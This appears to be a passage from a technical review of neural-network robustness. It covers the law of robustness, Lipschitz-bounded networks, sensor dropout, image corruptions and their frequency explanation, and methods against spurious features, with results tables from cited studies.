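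Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, used the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead of the Lipschitz constant, because the latter depends on the scale of a classifier's scores. They proved that a classifier that fits noisy labels with only about $n$ parameters must have a small average distance, and that a large average distance again requires about $nd$ parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger distances and better test accuracy.

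The isoperimetry assumption is harder to drop. It holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere, but nobody has shown that it holds for photographs. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends the law to a wider family of single-peaked distributions. For arbitrary bounded data, *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a lower limit of order $n^{1/d}$ from *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, which is almost no restriction.

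### Larger Lipschitz-bounded networks

LipNeXt fixes the Lipschitz constant at 1 and grows to billions of parameters, so it partly tests the law. If size limits smooth networks, larger versions should do better. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, Hu and colleagues widened the network from about 64 million to 1 billion parameters. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, or 1.6 to 2.0 points per doubling, and ordinary accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%. However, Hu and colleagues report 26.8% for a 128-layer network in one comparison and 28.9% for the same network in another, so the individual steps are less reliable than the overall trend.

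The trend agrees with the law but doesn't confirm its formula. On CIFAR-10, the smaller LipNeXt has fewer than 154 million parameters and the larger one has more. From the smaller model to the larger, certified accuracy rose by only two points at a radius of 36/255 and fell from 59.2% to 58.8% at 72/255. The law's constants are unknown, so accuracy wouldn't necessarily jump at 154 million. The law is also stated for inputs with a typical length of about 1, while a CIFAR-10 image can have a length of up to 55, so LipNeXt's constant of 1 is a much weaker restriction than the same number in the theorem.

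Adding generated images helped LipNeXt, even though under the law, having more training examples (a larger $n$) makes smooth fitting harder. The law concerns fitting the training data, whereas poor generalisation limited the larger CIFAR-10 networks, as it did in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust networks for ImageNet might need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, based on 14 million images and an effective dimension in the thousands. The standard 1,000-class version has 1.28 million training images, which reduces the estimate about tenfold. An effective dimension of 40 would reduce it further, to about 50 million parameters. LipNeXt's 2 billion parameters could therefore be too few or forty times the number needed, so developers can't use the estimate to decide how large a robust network needs to be.

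### Why adversarial training discards weak features

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examines what a very small model loses through smoothness training. The model compresses 100 inputs into 20 internal values and then reconstructs them. It can represent more than 20 inputs because most are zero at any one time, so several can share the same internal values, which researchers call superposition. Earlier work had found that adversarial training reduces superposition but had not explained why.

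Elimadi multiplied 30 inputs by 6 to make them strong and 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. Adversarial training made the model ignore exactly the 70 weak inputs at all four levels of sparsity tested. At the two highest levels, where the fewest inputs were active at once, an ordinarily trained model represented all 100. The adversarially trained model showed less superposition because it represented fewer inputs.

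The clean result depends a good deal on the experiment's design. The attack's length was roughly 1, a tenth of the average input's, while no weak input exceeded 0.2. An attacker could therefore overwrite any weak input completely, and the model lost little by ignoring it. The model also reconstructs its inputs rather than classifying them, so "weak" here means small, whereas the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues are fragile but useful for predicting a label. Elimadi acknowledges that the toy setting is only an approximation.

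Still, the direction is the same as in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, where adversarial training also discarded the weak inputs. Dropout tends to do the opposite, moving weight towards them.

### Theorems and measurements

Tsipras and colleagues proved their limit of $19\delta$ for a problem they constructed, and the result that a robust classifier can exist without being easy to learn is also about a constructed problem. Yang and colleagues' existence proof applies to any separated classes, but they measured separation only in finite collections of images. The law of robustness has been proved for a broad range of models, but it relies on an assumption about the data that nobody has verified for photographs.

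The findings on the accuracy of networks trained on relabelled images, the gap between training and test robustness, the effects of dropout and the scaling of LipNeXt come from measurements, as does the evidence of lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary accuracy among Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained and TRADES networks was 86.4%, against 93.9% for ordinary training. None of the methods they tested eliminated this loss, but no theorem establishes that it is unavoidable for real photographs.

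## Missing inputs, corrupted images and spurious features, 2017 onwards

How well dropout and smoothness methods cope with distribution shift depends largely on how closely the shift resembles the changes made during training. A failed sensor closely resembles input dropout, but fog on a photograph is quite unlike the small changes that smoothness methods guard against. A spurious feature can cause errors even when the input is undamaged.

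### Failed sensors

Equipment usually fails one device at a time, and a single device may supply thousands of input dimensions. Sensor dropout therefore sets all the values from randomly chosen sensors to zero during training. When the sensors are of different kinds, such as a camera and a microphone, researchers call this modality dropout.

Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, tested detectors separately for robustness to failed sensors and to weak signals. The data were earthquake recordings, vibrations along an optical fibre in a geothermal well, and vibrations of industrial machines, all converted to eight channels of 256 measurements. Training dropped each channel with probability 0.2 but always kept at least one. Kurosawa's own design, CEPHALON, has eight parallel branches and three output units that can substitute for each other.

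The table gives the chance that a detector scores a random recording with an event higher than a random recording without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At 0 dB the added noise has as much power as the signal, and at −5 dB it has about three times as much.

| Detector | All sensors | 4 of 8 lost | 7 of 8 lost | Noise, 0 dB | Noise, −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON, no sensor dropout | 1.000 | 0.741 | 0.543 | 0.808 | 0.603 |
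| CEPHALON | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.586 | 0.970 | 0.899 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.744 | 0.93 | 0.512 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.82 | 0.502 |
| Small transformer | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.698 | 0.89 | 0.698 |

Sensor dropout raised CEPHALON's score from 0.741 to 0.982 when half the sensors were missing, and didn't lower it when all the sensors worked. The simple convolutional networks did at least as well with the same training, so protection against failed sensors doesn't require a special design. The benefit also extended to conditions that were rare in training, where the masks removed four or more channels only about 6% of the time.

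Kurosawa again credits the training for CEPHALON's performance on weak signals. Leaving out sensor dropout cut its score at −5 dB by 0.30, while switching off all but one branch and one output unit cut it by only 0.05. But the two convolutional networks also trained with sensor dropout and performed close to chance at −5 dB, so something else in CEPHALON's design must matter too. Kurosawa suggests that simple detectors can gain a meaningful share of this noise resistance from sensor dropout, but reports no simple detectors trained without it. It is not surprising that a network can tolerate lost sensors but not noise, because four clean sensors remain after four are lost, while noise can affect every channel.

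Some recordings are much noisier than others, so a single dropout rate may not suit them all. In *DropoutTS*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) set the rate of hidden dropout separately for each example in a forecasting task. Their method splits a time series into frequencies, keeps the strong ones and treats the rest as noise, with more noise leading to a higher dropout rate. They report an average improvement of 9.8% over six existing forecasting models. A real sudden event also spreads over many frequencies, so the method could mistake it for noise.

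The evidence from mixed sensors is weaker. *PULSE* (2026), which presents a dataset of daily activities, tests modality dropout at a rate of 0.3 on motion capture, body-worn motion sensors, muscle sensors and eye tracking. Modality dropout raised the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.056 when motion capture was missing (p = 0.040) and by 0.074 when the body-worn motion sensors were missing (p = 0.093). Only the first gain was statistically significant, and even that is modest evidence given eight test conditions and five splits of the data. With all the sensors working, the score did not change significantly.

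Sensors can also degrade without failing completely. In *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation*, Hosseini, Vuckovic and colleagues (2026) trained a network to aim a radio beam at a moving vehicle using a camera, a laser scanner and GPS. In each training example, the sensors were intact, missing, partly degraded or a mixture of these. They also used a separate loss for each sensor to encourage the network to learn from all three. The network remained robust in tests that included worse degradation than in training, while a version without these two measures deteriorated substantially.

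Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) found in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* that dropping sensors at random can do harm. They trained a two-armed robot on six tasks, such as closing a zipper and folding a towel, with camera images, motor currents and a written instruction as inputs. Their method uses the network's attention weights to estimate which kind of input the network relies on most, then drops that kind. The opponent in the feature-deletion game also removed the inputs that mattered most to the classifier.

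In the tests with interruptions, all camera images disappeared for a random 10% of the robot's planning steps. The ordinarily trained robot succeeded in 14 of 30 trials with all its inputs and in only 2 of 30 with the interruptions. With targeted dropout, it succeeded in 15 of 30 in both conditions. A robot trained with randomly chosen dropout succeeded in only 4 of 30 even with all its inputs, so the researchers did not test it further.

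That last comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of sensor, because the random version also lacked a loss term that encourages balanced attention. There were only five trials per task, and targeted dropout did worse in some cases that the totals don't show. Even with all its inputs, the robot with targeted dropout never closed the zipper, while the ordinary one did so in three of five trials.

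### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmarks apply 15 corruptions, each at five strengths, to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) uses the CIFAR-10 version to compare ordinary training with a gradient penalty, Gaussian noise on every training image, and adversarial training. The adversarial changes had a Euclidean length of at most 0.1, far smaller than usual.

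| Corruption | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 83.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 63.5% | 76.0% | 77.2% |
| Motion blur | 79.1% | 78.9% | 72.0% | 82.3% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 85.3% | 88.6% | 90.2% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 91.9% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 83.1% | 71.5% | 77.5% |
| Lowered contrast | 76.4% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 63.5% |
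| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 78.3% | 80.5% | 83.4% |

All three methods raised average performance but reduced it on images with fog or lowered contrast. Noise training gained 41 points on noise but lost 17 on fog and 18 on contrast. Its average is also somewhat inflated, because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions.

The three columns differ a good deal, even though noise and adversarial training both act as gradient penalties for small enough changes. Kireev and colleagues conclude that a gradient penalty can't account for what noise and adversarial training achieve.

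Noise training has its own weakness, because the network almost never trains on images only slightly different from the originals. An image in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input values, and random noise on that many values almost always has nearly the same overall magnitude. Kireev and colleagues found that the network's loss was lowest near the noise strength used in training and rose when the noise was weaker or stronger. Leaving half the training images clean largely fixed this and raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%, though accuracy on fog (78.7%) and contrast (66.3%) remained lower than with ordinary training.

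The harm from adversarial training grows with its strength. Accuracy in fog fell from 88.5% to 77.5% when training allowed changes of length 0.1, to 61.5% at 0.5 and to 54.1% at 1.0. When training instead limited changes in the L-infinity norm to 1 brightness level, average accuracy over the corruptions was 82.7%. At 8 levels, the usual strength in work on attacks, it was 73.8%, slightly below ordinary training. Networks meant to withstand attacks therefore need different settings from those meant to withstand bad weather.

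The gains are smaller on larger photographs. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, even the well-chosen setting raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that standard adversarial training could greatly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs, again especially in fog and at low contrast. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models and reported a trade-off between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural changes among models with the same architecture.

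### The explanation by spatial frequency

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained the pattern by spatial frequency. Random noise contains more fine detail, or high frequencies, than natural images do, and blur removes fine detail. Fog and lowered contrast mainly alter broad patterns, or low frequencies. If noise training and adversarial training make a network ignore fine detail, it must rely more on the broad patterns that fog disturbs.

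They checked this by adding patterns of a single frequency to the test images. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training greatly reduced the sensitivity to high frequencies but slightly increased it at the lowest. When strong noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two networks.

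Filtering out high frequencies before classification had a similar effect to noise training. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 89.3% on images with Gaussian blur, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on images with fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on images with lowered contrast.

In *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, Chan, Ong and Tan (2022) changed the network's frequency preference directly with a penalty on the balance of high and low frequencies in the input gradient. They added this penalty to networks adversarially trained with the one-step attack.

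| Training | Unaltered | Fog | Lowered contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 86.2% | 75.1% |
| Adversarial | 84.8% | 63.0% | 44.1% |
| Adversarial, gradient pushed to high frequencies | 83.2% | 67.2% | 50.9% |
| Adversarial, gradient pushed to low frequencies | 79.9% | 56.6% | 42.0% |

The results are in the predicted directions, although the fog and contrast figures for the two middle rows varied by three or four points between runs. Even the better of these networks performed far worse than an ordinarily trained one. In an otherwise ordinary network, pushing the gradient to low frequencies reduced the overall corruption error by about 4%, left fog accuracy almost unchanged and lowered contrast accuracy by 1.7 points. A penalty on high-frequency gradients, such as Fourier gradient regularisation, may therefore reduce accuracy only modestly when it replaces adversarial training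 instead of adding to it.

The frequency explanation does not provide a way to prepare a network for fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added random noise that had the same average frequency content as fog, and accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not broad patterns, because natural images consist mostly of broad patterns. A simpler difference is that the noise is as likely to darken a region as to brighten it, whereas fog always veils the image.

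Training on fog works better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) added foggy images to a drone detector's training data. The detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.320 in moderate fog but only by 0.071 in heavy fog, from 0.022 to 0.093. The clear-sky score fell by about 9%.

Training on a varied mixture of image transformations can improve accuracy on corrupted images even when the mixture leaves out the corruptions used in testing. Yin and colleagues tried AutoAugment, an automatically chosen mixture, after removing its brightness and contrast changes. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 90.0% to 94.6% on images with fog and from 82.3% to 95.3% on images with lowered contrast. It did better than any of the smoothness methods on those corruptions and also improved accuracy on unaltered images.

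Noise training may do less harm if networks get it only occasionally. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) fine-tuned ImageNet networks on clean images, but used noisy images for about every fifth full pass through the data and scaled down the resulting updates. For a vision transformer, occasional Gaussian noise lowered the error from 70.7% to 67.3% in fog, from 81.8% to 79.3% at lowered contrast, and from 20.1% to 19.5% on unaltered images. For a ResNet-50, noise that set random pixel values to their minimum or maximum worked better, lowering the error from 87.3% to 85.9% in fog and from 95.1% to 94.3% at lowered contrast.

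Those baselines are surprisingly weak. Yin and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 43% of foggy photographs, about half as many, and noise training raised that to 53%. Wiemann and colleagues' results show that noise need not increase errors on foggy photographs, but this may not hold for a stronger baseline. Noise did not always help in their own experiments either, as the vision transformer's fog error rose from 64.8% to 66.0% when they combined on-or-off noise with another training method.

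Some networks lose accuracy in fog because they use broad, low-frequency patterns as a shortcut. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studied tasks in which texture should decide the answer. Even the mildest fog lowered accuracy by as much as 70%, and removing low frequencies from the images improved accuracy by up to 40%. Noise training does the opposite by favouring low frequencies, so smoothing a network could strengthen such a shortcut.

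### Why deletion and smoothness miss spurious features

Yin and colleagues describe an artificial version of MNIST in which the position of a single pixel reveals the digit. A network can classify the training images perfectly by finding that pixel, but it does badly when the pixel is missing. Input dropout at a rate of 0.5 hides the pixel half the time, so the network also has to learn the shapes of the digits.

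If ten pixels each reveal the digit, dropout at a rate of 0.5 removes all ten in only about one in 1,000 images ($0.5^{10}$ is 1/1,024), and the network can use any that remain. A background usually covers thousands of pixels, so dropout will almost never hide all of them. Sensor dropout avoids this problem by deleting all of one sensor's inputs, but doing the same for a cue requires knowing which inputs carry it.

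Even when dropout hides the cue, it prepares the network only for images where the cue is missing. Whenever the pixel was visible in training, it indicated the correct digit, so the network had no examples from which to learn to ignore it when it indicates the wrong digit in new images.

Dropout and smoothness regularisation may both favour a cue that is spread across many pixels. Suppose a bird covers 5% of a photograph and the background covers the rest, with all the pixels equally bright and equally predictive of the label in the training data. For a linear score of fixed size, dropout's penalty is smallest when every pixel contributes equally, so 95% of the score comes from the background. The squared L2 norm of the gradient is smallest at the same point. Real networks and photographs are more complicated, but the example shows that neither penalty distinguishes a bird from its background.

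Smoothness methods also deal with changes much smaller than a change of background. If a new background changes 95% of the values in a standard-size ImageNet photograph by 50 brightness levels each, the image moves a Euclidean distance of about 74. The tests of ImageNet certificates went no further than a distance of 3. A network can change its answer gradually over a distance of 74, so it can be extremely smooth and still rely entirely on the background. A certificate for one of its wrong answers would show only that small changes to the image don't alter that answer.

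Direct tests of smoothness are consistent with this. Stylised ImageNet replaces the texture of each photograph with that of an unrelated painting but keeps the shapes, so a classifier that relies on texture will fail. Kireev and colleagues tested their networks on a 100-class version and on a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of object.

| Training | Original photographs | Stylised images | Renditions |
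|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6% | 16.6% | 33.2% |
| Gaussian noise on all images | 86.4% | 17.1% | 31.2% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 83.8% | 18.9% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.3% | 17.7% | 33.2% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 86.5% | 18.1% | 33.2% |
| Stylised images | 86.6% | 62.5% | 35.1% |

Noise and adversarial training gained at most 2.3 points on the stylised images and nothing on the renditions. Training on stylised images gained 46 points on the stylised images, as expected when training and test images come from the same source, but only 2 on the renditions. The adversarial training was weak because the researchers had chosen its strength for corrupted images, so stronger training might have had more effect on texture. Wiemann and colleagues' occasional noise lowered the vision transformer's error on the full set of renditions from 55.9% to 53.8%.

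### Penalising inputs that people have marked

If someone knows which inputs are irrelevant, a gradient penalty can act on those inputs alone. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed this in *Right for the Right Reasons*. With $a_j=1$ for an input that a person has marked as irrelevant and $a_j=0$ for the others, they added the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_j a_j\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\sum_k \log p_k(x)\Big)^2,$$

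where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. Summing over all the classes keeps the penalty strong when the network is confident, unlike a penalty on the gradient of the ordinary loss. With two classes and a score $s$, the gradient of the sum is $(1-2p)\,\nabla_x s$.

One test of the penalty used images of digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A model trained without the penalty classified fewer than two-thirds of the test digits correctly, while a model trained with the penalty on the square's pixels classified more than 90% correctly. Random dropout of pixels at a rate of 0.5 would hide all 16 pixels of such a square in only one of every 65,536 images on average.

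For a linear spam filter, marking "hurricane" as irrelevant in every email achieves no more than removing the word from the inputs. The penalty is more useful when the irrelevant inputs differ from one example to the next, as background pixels do. Someone then has to mark them in all, or at least enough, of the training images. The method also can't separate two cues that share pixels, such as the colour and shape of a digit. Like other gradient penalties, it controls the slope only at the training examples.

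When nobody knows beforehand which cue is spurious, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez suggested training several networks in turn, penalising each new one for relying on the same inputs as the earlier ones. This can produce networks that use different evidence, but a person still has to decide which one uses the right evidence.

Fel and colleagues followed the same principle when they applied a penalty to a background direction in a network's internal values. Using internal values helps when a cue has no fixed place in the image, but someone must still identify the direction that represents the cue.

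### When an easy feature starves the others

A network may ignore a reliable feature simply because it learned an easier one first. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) analysed this effect in *Gradient Starvation*. In two-class training, each example pushes its margin $m$ upwards with a strength of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

the slope of the usual loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$. This is 0.5 at the start, when the margin is zero. Suppose the background alone soon raises the margin to 5. The strength is then 0.007, so almost nothing is left to drive the network to learn about the bird.

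Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the size of the score itself:

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,m^2.$$

The ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but this one is smallest at a margin of about 1.63 for $\lambda=0.1$. Suppose the bird always contributes $v$ to the margin, while the background contributes $u$ when it matches the bird and $-u$ when it doesn't. The margins in the two cases are $v+u$ and $v-u$. Both can equal 1.63 only if $u=0$, so the best solution doesn't use the background.

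This argument holds only if some photographs have a background that doesn't match. If the background matches in every photograph, any $u$ and $v$ that add up to 1.63 are equally good, and the penalty doesn't distinguish the spurious feature from the other one. The bird must also predict the label reliably, because if the background predicts the training labels better than the bird does, the best solution will use the background.

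Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and very few of the blond people were men. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of hair colour and sex rose from about 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from about 95% to 92%. A method that used labels for each person's sex during training reached about 88% on the worst combination. Spectral decoupling does not need those labels for every training image, but tuning it for the worst combination still requires some images labelled by sex.
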